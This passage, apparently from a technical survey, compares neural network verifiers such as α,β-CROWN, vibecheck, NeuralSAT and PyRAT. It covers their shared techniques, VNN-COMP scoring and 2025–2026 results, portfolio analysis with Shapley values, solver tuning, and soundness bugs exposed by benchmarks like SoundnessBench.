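The clearest case of shared code is auto_LiRPA, a library for linear bound propagation that Kaidi Xu, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues introduced in 2020. α,β-CROWN uses it to compute all its linear bounds. The library runs on GPUs and handles convolutional, residual and recurrent networks as well as Transformers. It also supports many functions besides ReLU, including tanh, sigmoid and trigonometric functions. A team that starts from scratch has to work out a relaxation and a propagation rule for each of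 these operations.

Only two of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple, have entries that name the library. Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a minimal baseline. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and then α-CROWN. If both fail, it returns "unknown" rather than splitting the problem.

Comparing the two tools gives a rough idea of how much a verifier gets from the library alone. In the competition's main track, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Branching, cutting planes and the MILP solver probably account for much of the difference, but some of it may be because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU.

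Whether NeuralSAT uses the LiRPA library is less certain. Duong and colleagues write that it "adopts the LiRPA polytope" because this balances precision and speed well, and they cite the papers behind α,β-CROWN. The wording suggests that NeuralSAT uses the library, but the phrase refers to a type of relaxation, which the team could also have programmed themselves.

Other teams do not appear to use auto_LiRPA. CORA and NNV are MATLAB programs, so they cannot directly import a PyTorch library. nnenum's developers compare its linear bounds to DeepPoly and CROWN but mention no outside code for computing them. At least among the competition tools, more use the methods in auto_LiRPA than use the library itself.

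### Which tools combine which techniques

The next table summarises eight tools, mainly using their teams' descriptions in the competition reports. Marabou last entered in 2024, so its row relies on *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). A dash means the descriptions do not mention the technique, although the tool may still have it.

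| Tool | Linear bounds | Zonotopes or star sets | Input splitting | Neuron splitting | LP or MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | yes, with tuned slopes | – | yes | yes | MILP, on smaller networks |
| NeuralSAT | yes | – | – | yes, with clause learning | LP |
| PyRAT | – | zonotopes | yes, on smaller networks | yes, on larger ReLU networks | – |
| CORA | – | zonotopes | yes | yes | – |
| nnenum | yes, by 2023 | both | – | yes, by copying star sets | LP |
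| NNV | – | both | – | yes, in exact mode | LP |
| Marabou (2024) | yes, like DeepPoly's | – | yes | yes | LP, with Gurobi as an option |
| Bright | yes | – | – | yes | MILP, on selected pieces |

A few of the table's entries rest on other evidence. The entry for NeuralSAT's linear bounds is based on its 2023 paper, and the entry for Marabou's two kinds of splitting is based on the 2020 paper on its split-and-conquer mode. The table lists neuron splitting for Bright because its developers cite β-CROWN, which was designed to handle such splits. It lists LP for NNV because the star-set method requires solving linear programs.

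Every tool in the table separates the active and inactive cases of a neuron in some way, but they differ much more in how they compute bounds. Only nnenum's team describes both linear bounds and zonotopes. The teams behind PyRAT and CORA mention no LP or MILP solver. PyRAT came third in both 2025 and 2026, so a verifier can evidently do well on the competition's benchmarks without an exact solver.

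The competition reports also help to date some changes, but only roughly. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), nnenum's team described its DeepPoly- and CROWN-style bounds as new, and it repeated the same sentence a year later. In 2025, the team wrote that it had added them over the past few years. The bounds were therefore in place by 2023, and the 2024 description was out of date.

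Other changes are easier to date. α,β-CROWN's team listed BICCOS and better input splitting as new in 2024 and Clip-and-Verify as new in 2025. CORA's 2024 entry mainly describes polynomial zonotopes, a curved generalisation of zonotopes. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues reported that CORA used ordinary zonotopes, split inputs and neurons at the same time, and repeatedly narrowed the set of inputs that might be unsafe.

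Some techniques move when a researcher joins or starts another project. Elena Botoeva worked on Venus and later on both NeVer2 and Bright. NeVer2, which entered the 2024 competition, represents the verification problem with star sets, uses symbolic bounds to find the unstable neurons, and then branches on those neurons. Venus had also combined symbolic bounds with an exact method. Botoeva may have brought this idea to NeVer2, but the descriptions do not show which parts of the tool she contributed.

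### Vibecheck

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI model writes the code. Bak described the project in *Verifying Neural Networks with Vibe Coding*, published in July 2026.

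Vibecheck combines methods from nearly every family: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, a MILP solver, slopes tuned in the style of α-CROWN, and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver for splitting. It came second in both tracks of the 2026 competition. In the main track, it settled 3,108 of 3,373 instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

Vibecheck also did well on new kinds of problems. Four of the six benchmarks in the second track were new in 2026, and their specifications used a new format that can describe properties of several networks at once. Vibecheck scored 574 points in that track, against 600 for α,β-CROWN. But teams proposed and discussed the benchmarks from April to June, and tools were not due until mid-July. Bak and Wehbe could have tested vibecheck on these benchmarks while building it, so its results are weaker evidence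 of how it would handle an unfamiliar problem.

The gap between Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN was wider on a benchmark of image classifiers chosen partly because they are hard to verify. Its 60 instances include some that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. Vibecheck settled 33 of the 60, α,β-CROWN 38 and NeuralSAT 20.

The project shows that two experts with a coding agent can now turn published techniques into a competitive verifier in a couple of months. α,β-CROWN took years, but its team had to invent many of its methods and find out which ones worked. Bak and Wehbe could start from published papers, open-source verifiers and public benchmarks, so their two months went into combining existing ideas.

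It is also unclear whether people without Bak and Wehbe's experience could do the same. Bak wrote nnenum, and Wehbe worked on its 2026 version. VNN-COMP lists Bak as one of its two general chairs for 2026. Both knew which methods to ask for and were well placed to notice when a result looked wrong. Their competition entry does not give the hours they worked or the cost of using the model, so we cannot use it to estimate the savings precisely.

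Other new tools in 2026 had more trouble. Bright still supported only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. Agate, which David Shriver wrote alone, combined interval bounds with input splitting and a search for counterexamples, but a late bug made its counterexamples invalid and it scored zero. Neither team reported using a coding agent in its entry, but the teams differed in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much Claude Code contributed.

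Vibecheck's results also don't show which techniques it needs, because the competition ran the whole tool. It would take an ablation to find out whether star sets, for example, still help once the GPU solver is in place.

The origin of a technique is also harder to trace when a model writes the code. A programmer who reimplements a method usually knows which paper it came from, but a model can reproduce an idea from its training data without naming the source. Bak and Wehbe describe their branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new", and Vibecheck's only references in the competition report are to Bak's blog post and the tool's own code. The model may have adapted published methods, combined them in a new way or found something original, and the developers' statements do not establish which.

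### Are the best tools converging?

VNN-COMP's organisers have reported for several years that the competition's leading tools share one design. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the top three tools that year, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet, all combined linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the best tools in 2026.

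Verifiers moved to GPUs quickly. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that every team used only CPUs in 2020, but just one of the top four did in 2021, and none of the top three did in 2022.

The 2024 results do not fit this trend. α,β-CROWN won on a machine with a GPU, but Brix and colleagues list PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and NNV in the next four places, and all four ran on machines without one. They place NeuralSAT, which used a GPU, eighth, but George Mason University's *George Mason’s ROARS lab retains its ranking as a leader* (2025) places it second. Even if NeuralSAT came second, three of the top five tools ran without a GPU.

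Changes in which tools compete explain part of this. MN-BaB and VeriNet, two of the three GPU tools that led in 2022, did not compete in 2024. Marabou, which relies on an exact solver and ran on a CPU, has not competed since 2024. The leading tools can therefore look more similar or less similar than the year before, even if no team has changed its methods.

By 2026, the top four tools all ran on machines with GPUs and used some form of branch and bound. Under a broad definition, they also all used linear bound propagation. PyRAT, which placed third, propagates zonotopes, and these are close enough to Fast-Lin's linear bounds that it can reasonably be counted. A definition limited to methods like CROWN would exclude it. The other tools also have distinctive features outside this shared design, such as NeuralSAT's clause learning and vibecheck's star sets.

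Better evidence of convergence comes from developers who had experience with other approaches and still moved towards the leading design. Botoeva's earlier verifier, Venus, relied on a MILP solver running on CPUs, but Bright mainly uses bound propagation on a GPU. Bak's nnenum uses star sets on a CPU, while vibecheck adds a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver. PyRAT's team entered on a CPU machine in 2025 and chose one with a GPU in 2026.

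The scoring system favours tools that support many kinds of networks, because each benchmark carries equal weight and a tool earns nothing on a benchmark it cannot run. Linear bound propagation extends to many activation functions and architectures, so adopting it gives a tool a large advantage in the overall ranking, even where another method would work just as well.

On some benchmarks, other methods work just as well. In 2026, the star-set tools nnenum, NNV and n2v settled all 62 instances involving networks that predict how long aircraft equipment will last, as did the top four tools. NNV, which still needs a CPU to provide its full guarantees, came fifth overall in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

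## Evidence from competitions and independent comparisons

A verifier that uses a borrowed technique may perform well for other reasons, such as faster code or a better search for counterexamples. Ablations, developers' comparisons, competitions and independent studies all provide evidence about whether the technique helped, but they measure different things.

An ablation is the most direct test of a technique. It compares two versions of a tool that differ only in that technique, so any systematic difference in the results must come from it. The size of the effect still depends on the rest of the tool. For example, the lookahead method by Davis and colleagues helped Marabou much more than α,β-CROWN.

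Developers who compare their own tool with others choose the benchmarks and the competing tools, and they know how to set up their own tool better than the others. They can avoid some of these problems by adding a technique to an existing verifier. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) did this with an add-on for α,β-CROWN that tries out splits and records which neuron states imply others. On four image-classification benchmarks, the add-on increased the number of proofs and reduced the average time, while the lookahead took 0.2% to 6% of the running time. The add-on made no difference on false properties, because α,β-CROWN's initial attack had already found a counterexample to every property known to be false.

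A competition compares whole tools on the same instances, with each team choosing its own settings. The results show which tool performs best when experts configure it, but not which part of the tool is responsible for its performance. An independent study can include networks that the developers did not choose and run every tool with its default settings. This is closer to an ordinary user's experience, but a good algorithm may perform badly because its default settings are poor or its software cannot read a network.

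### How VNN-COMP scores tools

Under the 2026 rules described by Ladner and colleagues, a tool earns 10 points for each property it correctly proves or refutes and loses 150 for each incorrect result. It gets no points if it times out or returns "unknown". On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100, and the others score in proportion. A tool with negative points scores zero. A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks.

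One incorrect result therefore cancels 15 correct ones. On SoundnessBench, a synthetic benchmark with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN settled 59 of 60 instances and vibecheck settled 53. The organisers judged one of α,β-CROWN's answers incorrect, so it finished with 440 points and a score of 83, while vibecheck had 530 points and a score of 100.

Every benchmark has equal weight, so an instance counts for more on a small benchmark. One extra instance added 5.6 points to a tool's score on a benchmark with 18 instances, but only 0.09 on safeNLP, a text-classification benchmark with 1,080. Speed matters only if a tool would otherwise run out of time. The competition gave a bonus for speed in its early years, but Brix and colleagues report that it had dropped this by 2024.

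Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost about the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU. The other two have a GPU but fewer cores (8 and 32). In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on the machine with 32 cores and a GPU.

The teams also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track, the main one, if at least half the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. A team has little reason to vote for a benchmark that its tool cannot run. Even so, the 2026 regular track included a traffic-sign benchmark on which only three tools settled any instances.

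Teams can tune their tools for each benchmark. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, they had to choose their settings before the organisers released the final test sets. This made it harder to tune a tool to particular images, but teams could still tune it to the networks.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the highest possible score rose from 1,600 to 2,400. The table shows each tool's score and its percentage of that maximum.

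| Tool | 2025 score | Share of maximum | 2026 score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 98% | 2344.0 | 98% |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2278.6 | 95% |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 77% | 1813.6 | 76% |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 89% | 1725.5 | 72% |
| NNV | 796.4 | 50% | 1149.5 | 48% |
| CORA | 987.2 | 62% | 1055.5 | 44% |

Subtracting one year's score from the other's makes no sense. NeuralSAT gained 295 points, but its share of the maximum score fell from 89% to 72%. Its entries for both years list the same version of the code. If the listing wasn't simply left out of date, both changes came from the competition rather than the tool.

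Percentages do not solve the problem either, because each benchmark's scores are scaled to the best tool that year. In 2026, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales that came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 properties in a vision transformer benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 123 and therefore scored 61.5. If ACT had not entered, the same 123 proofs would have scored 100.

A verifier's score can also change within a single year when its rivals' results change. Kaulen and colleagues calculated the 2025 scores twice, because rounding errors made some counterexamples valid on one machine and invalid on another. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances under both methods, but its score was 1566.9 with no tolerance for rounding and 1600.0 with a small one, because changes in its rivals' results had altered the scale.

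The gap between first and second place in 2026 is also weak evidence about proof techniques. α,β-CROWN beat vibecheck by 65.4 points, of which 38.9 came from the traffic-sign benchmark. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and vibecheck found 22, but no tool proved anything.

### Small networks and image classifiers

Results on individual benchmarks reveal more about the tools' strengths. The next table shows how many instances each of six tools settled in 2026. The second column gives the number of inputs that can vary, and a dash means the tool settled no instances or did not take part.

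| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | CORA | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 184 | 92 |
| Image generators | 5 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 7 | – |
| Controller stability | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | – | – |
| safeNLP | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 963 | 897 | 823 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 | – | 33 |
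| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 | – | 35 |

PyRAT solved more instances than NeuralSAT on the benchmarks with few inputs, but fewer on the two large image benchmarks. This fits their splitting methods, since PyRAT splits the input region on small problems, while NeuralSAT's team describes only neuron splitting. The two tools also compute bounds differently, so splitting may not fully explain the difference. CORA solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances but none on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, although its team had entered it for both.

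The controller benchmark is an exception. It has just six inputs, but only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any of its properties. PyRAT's eight results there were all counterexamples. The time limit averaged less than half a minute per instance, so a slower tool may have failed even if its method was suitable.

The best tools tied on several other benchmarks. On one, whose networks approximate controllers with four inputs, nine tools solved all 60 instances, so it is now useful only for catching tools with basic problems.

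### A verifier without branching

SuperSimple, a baseline that gives up if an attack, CROWN and α-CROWN all fail, settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 regular track. That is about half as many as the best verifier, α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164.

Most of SuperSimple's results were counterexamples, however. It found 1,007, or 85% as many as α,β-CROWN (1,182), but proved only 544 properties, or 27% as many as α,β-CROWN (1,982). The safeNLP benchmark also inflates its total. It accounts for 823 of the instances SuperSimple settled, more than half, and its networks have just one hidden layer of 128 neurons. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple settled 728 instances and α,β-CROWN settled 2,084.

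The gap in proofs reflects more than branching, because α,β-CROWN also has other techniques, benchmark-specific settings and a GPU. SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, where α,β-CROWN proved 266 properties in all. α-CROWN may have been too slow on a CPU for the limit of about 100 seconds per instance.

SuperSimple also seems to have had software problems. It solved no instances on eight benchmarks, which account for 375 of α,β-CROWN's proofs, or about a quarter of the gap between the two tools. On one of these benchmarks, which uses networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft equipment, eight other tools found all 17 counterexamples, but SuperSimple found none. Finding counterexamples does not require branching, so SuperSimple probably failed to read or run those networks. To isolate the effect of branching, someone would have to run α,β-CROWN with and without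 it on the same GPU.

SuperSimple's results show which benchmarks have become too easy, which was one reason for entering it. On a malware-detection benchmark, it proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. Any verifier with a competent implementation of α-CROWN should do well there, whatever else it includes.

### Marginal contributions and Shapley values

A ranking does not show whether a lower-placed tool can settle instances that the winner cannot. If it can, its techniques may be worth borrowing. One way to find out is to treat the tools as a portfolio, in which an instance counts as settled if at least one tool settles it. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances the portfolio would lose without it. For a portfolio V that settles s(V) instances, the marginal contribution of tool v is

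s(V) − s(V without v).

Suppose tools A and B both settle instances 1 to 6, and tool C settles only instances 7 and 8. Removing either A or B loses nothing, because the other settles the same instances, but removing C loses two. So A and B have marginal contributions of 0 and C has 2, although A and B each settle three times as many instances as C.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging the number of new instances a tool adds over every order in which the tools could join the portfolio. Three tools can join in six orders. A adds 6 instances in the three orders where it joins before B and none in the other three, so its Shapley value is 3. B also gets 3, and C gets 2 because it always adds two instances. The values add up to 8, the number of instances the portfolio settles. In effect, the Shapley value divides the credit for each instance equally among the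 tools that settle it.

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, used both measures to compare eight complete verifiers. The comparison, titled *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, included only verifiers that had reached the top five in the 2021 or 2022 competition or that ran under DNNV, a common interface for verifiers. It covered 79 networks from earlier papers and public collections, 41 for classifying digits and 38 for classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. Each verifier was run on 100 robustness properties for each network it could process, with default settings and a limit of one hour per property. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

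The next table gives results for ReLU networks without max-pooling, when each pixel could change by up to 0.012. Each dataset had 2,500 instances. BaDNB is a GPU-based successor to BaB. König calculated the contributions separately for CPU and GPU tools.

| Verifier | Digits: settled | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | CIFAR-10: settled | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
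| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| α,β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |

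On digit instances, α,β-CROWN settled the most and had the highest Shapley value, but its marginal contribution was zero because MN-BaB or BaDNB also settled each of them. Neurify settled half as many digit instances as VeriNet but had the largest marginal contribution of any CPU tool. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB settled 250 instances that neither of the other GPU tools could.

König concluded that the leading tools complement each other and that no single one represents the state of the art. Running two tools in parallel also helped when they split one tool's time limit between them. With half an hour each, VeriNet and nnenum together settled 1,817 digit instances, 18 more than VeriNet settled alone in an hour. Neurify and VeriNet together settled 963 CIFAR-10 instances, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

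The best tool can also depend on the type of network or the size of the allowed pixel changes. On digit classifiers that use tanh instead of ReLU, VeriNet settled 556 of 600 instances and α,β-CROWN settled 319. Marabou became more useful as the allowed changes grew. Across nine sizes, it settled 784 digit instances that no other CPU tool could, compared with 20 at the size shown in the table.

### How much the differences owe to algorithms

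Some of this variety has little to do with proof techniques. On CIFAR-10, 2,262 of the 2,364 instances that the GPU tools together settled were counterexamples, so those columns mainly measure how well the tools search for counterexamples. In a separate count of proofs, BaDNB had 86, α,β-CROWN 61 and MN-BaB 16. The digit results are better evidence about bounding and branching because almost all of them were proofs.

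Software errors had a large effect too. Every CPU tool failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances because of unsupported network structures or unexplained errors. BaDNB's low total on digits has the same cause. Neurify could not process images stored as three-dimensional arrays, which explains most of the digit instances it left unsettled. These failures matter to users, but they do not show that the underlying algorithms have different strengths.

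Marginal contribution is also sensitive to wrong answers, because it counts only results that no other tool has confirmed. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof that only one tool reports is harder to check.

König also reanalysed the 2022 competition and found much less variety among the GPU tools. α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet all competed, but only α,β-CROWN had a marginal contribution above zero in any of the three categories of networks. Among the CPU tools, Marabou settled 36 instances involving convolutional or residual networks that no other tool could, compared with α,β-CROWN's marginal contribution of 15.

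König thinks the two sets of results differ mainly because the competition tested robustness on only 17 image classifiers, compared with 79 in the study. Tuning is another plausible reason, since the competition teams had adapted their tools to the benchmarks and König used default settings. The study differed from the competition in both respects, so its results don't show how much each one mattered.

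In the 2026 results, the winner, α,β-CROWN, left 209 instances unsettled, so combining it with all 12 other entries could have raised its total by at most 6.6%. If ACT's proofs are correct, it settled at least 77 of those instances, all on vision transformers. α,β-CROWN had been tuned and its team had seen the benchmarks, so a user with a different network might benefit more from a second tool.

### Tuning

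Settings can matter as much as algorithms. König tested this in the next chapter of the same thesis by tuning Gurobi, the MILP solver used in Venus and in Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify. The developers of both verifiers had left Gurobi at its default settings. König selected 62 settings that affect speed and searched automatically for better values.

No single combination of settings worked well on every instance. One was 500 times faster than the defaults on one instance but timed out on another that the defaults could solve. König therefore built small portfolios of settings that run in parallel and stop as soon as one finds the answer. Building a portfolio took 192 hours of search, plus time for validation.

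On a digit classifier trained for robustness, the portfolios reduced average CPU time by a factor of 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. On a digit classifier from the Venus paper, the factors were 1.6 and 7.3, and Venus also ran about three times faster on ACAS Xu. These averages leave out instances that none of the untuned versions could solve. The portfolios also reduced timeouts on both digit classifiers.

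These gains are as large as many that developers attribute to new algorithms. When Botoeva and colleagues added dependency analysis to Venus, its average time fell by about a third. König switched off that technique and Venus's other special cuts while building the portfolios, so that the search could also tune Gurobi's cuts. The two experiments measured time differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. But the results suggest that an untuned solver can make a verifier's own techniques look more or less useful than they are.

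GPU-based verifiers have many settings as well. *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN* (Kaulen and Hoos, 2026) studies them, and Konstantin Kaulen's entry for SuperSimple cites that paper on how complex such tools are to configure. NeuralSAT's developers do not tune it for the competition, whereas NNV's team chooses its methods for each benchmark. Part of the gap between NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN may therefore come from settings. The organisers of the 2025 and 2026 competitions suggested reducing tuning in future.

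### Hardware, code and the choice of benchmarks

Machines that cost the same are not equally useful to every tool. A CPU tool could use a 64-core machine to work on 64 instances at once, but this would not improve its score because the competition times each instance separately. A GPU tool usually needs the whole GPU for one instance. The organisers have proposed a batch mode, which could help CPU tools.

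In another adjustment for cost, König cut the GPU tools' time limit in proportion to rental prices. Renting a machine similar to the one that ran the GPU tools cost 46.9 times as much per hour as renting a small CPU machine, so the limit fell from an hour to about 77 seconds. α,β-CROWN still settled 2,245 of the digit instances, two fewer than before, while BaDNB's total on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,332 to 2,217. The GPU tools were often still the cheapest way to settle an instance, although Marabou made the largest marginal contribution on digit classifiers when König combined all nine sizes of change. König describes the exercise as illustrative because the hardware matches are approximate and prices change.

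The gap between NNV and its Python successor n2v suggests that code quality can matter more than either hardware or method. König ran VeriNet through DNNV, which used an older version than the standalone tool, so the study may understate what VeriNet could do.

Teams also propose many of the benchmarks, which could give them an advantage, but there was little sign of this in 2026. CORA came eighth on the benchmark its team proposed, and NeuralSAT tied for third on one proposed by members of its group. α,β-CROWN came second on SoundnessBench, which its team had proposed. A less visible advantage is that developers have spent years improving their tools on old benchmarks such as ACAS Xu.

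The way a proposer selects instances can also favour or penalise one tool. For the 2026 benchmark of hard image classifiers, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties and chose 60 based on its running time, including 18 it had failed to settle. This put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because the selection didn't take into account how the other tools performed. It still settled more of the 60 than any other tool, so its lead might well have been larger on an unselected set.

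## Whether combined verifiers give correct answers

Speed comparisons can reward wrong answers, because a verifier that reports a proof without finishing the verification will usually be faster than one that finishes it. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

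False proofs are more dangerous than false counterexamples, which anyone can expose by running the network on them. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) uses this check to find the faulty tool when two verifiers disagree. If the claimed counterexample violates the property, the tool that reported a proof is wrong; otherwise, the tool that reported the counterexample is wrong. The method can't detect an error that both tools make, which may happen when they share a library.

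### How combining parts can add errors

Rounding alone can change a verdict when a bound is close to the threshold. In the two-neuron network, y reaches 2 when x₁ = 1, so the property y < 2 is false. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 2 is about 1.9999999. If rounding lowers the verifier's upper bound from 2 to that number, the verifier wrongly reports that the property holds.

Tolerances can also cause the opposite mistake. The property y < 2.00001 is true, but a program that allows errors of up to 0.0001 in its constraints would accept x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 as a counterexample, even though y = 2 there.

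A verifier can keep rounding errors from invalidating its proofs by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. This is harder on a GPU, where standard libraries round to the nearest representable number and may add terms in a different order from one run to the next. The PyRAT team promised floating-point soundness without qualification in its 2025 competition entry. For its 2026 entry, the team switched to a machine with a GPU and promises soundness only on a CPU.

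MILP solvers also have tolerances. By default, Gurobi treats a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. In the usual encoding, the constraint h ≤ uδ should force an inactive neuron's output h to 0, because the binary variable δ is 0. If δ can be 0.00001, h can reach 0.00002 when u, the upper bound on the neuron's input, is 2, and 0.1 when u is 10,000. Tight bounds from linear propagation therefore make the solver more reliable as well as faster. This error enlarges the set of solutions, so it produces false counterexamples. Rounding inside the solver can also make it discard a branch that contains a real counterexample, which produces a false proof.

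*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) provides a rare direct comparison of a method with and without a solver. It tests verifiers on a network that Zombori and colleagues designed in 2021 to trigger numerical errors in them. The network was not robust on any of the 100 test images, so any proof of robustness was false. DeepPoly reported no proofs, but RefinePoly, which adds a MILP solver to DeepPoly, reported false ones, as did MIPVerify and MN-BaB. The 64-bit versions of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN reported none.

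Errors can also arise when one part of a verifier passes information to another. Intermediate bounds that are too narrow make the verifier unsound even if its solver is perfect. A mistake in a learned clause or cutting plane from one subproblem can also remove counterexamples from many others.

A verifier can compute correct bounds and learn a correct clause, yet still give a wrong answer by reusing the clause on a larger region than the one where it was learned. Suppose x₂ lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and the verifier first examines x₁ between −1 and −0.1. There a + b = 2x₁ is negative, so a and b cannot both be active. If the verifier stores this as a clause and reuses it when x₁ ranges over [−1, 1], only the other three cases remain, and y is at most 1 in all of them. The verifier then reports a proof of y < 1.5, although y = 2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

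### SoundnessBench's hidden counterexamples

On most benchmarks, a false proof can be detected only if some tool finds a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues, some of whom develop α,β-CROWN, therefore trained networks to contain counterexamples known in advance. They trained each network to misclassify these inputs by a small margin. They also trained it to resist attacks everywhere else, so that a verifier's initial search would probably find nothing.

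The group then attacked each network with up to 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and with a second suite of attacks. They discarded any planted counterexample the attacks found, which left 206 across 26 small networks. The benchmark also includes ordinary instances, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

Three of the verifiers reported false proofs:

| Verifier | Networks affected | False proofs | Source of the fault |
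|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | two with average pooling | 10 of 10 with neuron splitting, 7 of 10 with input splitting | auto_LiRPA |
| NeuralSAT | the same two | 10 of 10 with neuron splitting, 4 of 10 with input splitting | auto_LiRPA |
| Marabou, 2023 version | one with tanh, two vision transformers | 29 of 30 | unknown, possibly its use of Gurobi |

Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its average. The auto_LiRPA library was written as if the window always moved by its own width, and it silently returned wrong bounds when the window moved by a different amount. The bug also affected NeuralSAT, which shows that NeuralSAT used the library itself, a point its developers' description had left unclear. Because both verifiers relied on the same library, their agreement was weak evidence that either was right. The library's developers fixed the bug, and both verifiers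 adopted the fix.

Marabou's developers suspected that its interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine caused its false claims, but Zhou and colleagues report no confirmed cause. Neither the 2024 version of Marabou nor PyRAT made any false claims, though neither could run the vision transformers.

Passing this benchmark is only limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because a verifier that times out on a false property still passes. The verifiers often ran out of time. On the ordinary instances for the simplest convolutional networks, no verifier proved more than half of the properties within the 100-second limit.

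### SAT ReLU and provably robust instances

SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark by Edoardo Manino, turns 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer each. Half of each network computes the formula, and the other half detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1, which the property then excludes. This avoids a problem in the original Reluplex construction, which also accepted 0.5. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the correct answer for each network is known.

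The 2026 competition did not yet use these known answers for scoring. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers plan to explore doing so. For now, a tool loses points for a false proof on SAT ReLU only if another tool submits a valid counterexample.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach to SoundnessBench and built networks for which the property is true. One construction passes each input x through

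t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β).

This equals t whenever x lies between α and β. If the whole input range lies between α and β, everything after this layer is constant, however large the rest of the network is. Another construction uses the difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b > c. This difference is never negative, but a verifier that relaxes the two neurons separately may be unable to prove this.

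The group ran five verifiers on 225 such instances, with ten minutes for each:

| Verifier | Proved | False counterexamples | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false counterexamples to numerical tolerances. Some appeared when they set the allowed change to 99.9% of the distance to the nearest real counterexample.

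Some labels are more certain than others. For the instances closest to the threshold, the group calculated that distance with a MILP solver, so those labels depend on the solver's accuracy. For the 22 polynomial networks, they searched for a violation from 50 random starting points and kept the instance if they found none. This is strong evidence that no violation exists, but not a proof. The other constructions have mathematical proofs.

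A separate test on false properties exposed a more serious bug. A counterexample for an image classifier can produce any of the wrong labels, so a verifier must rule them all out. One popular verifier, which the paper does not name, checked the labels one by one with a MILP solver but returned only the result for the last. If the network could produce an earlier wrong label but not the last one, the verifier reported the property as proved. The solver's answers were correct, but the code that combined them was wrong, and the developers have since fixed it.

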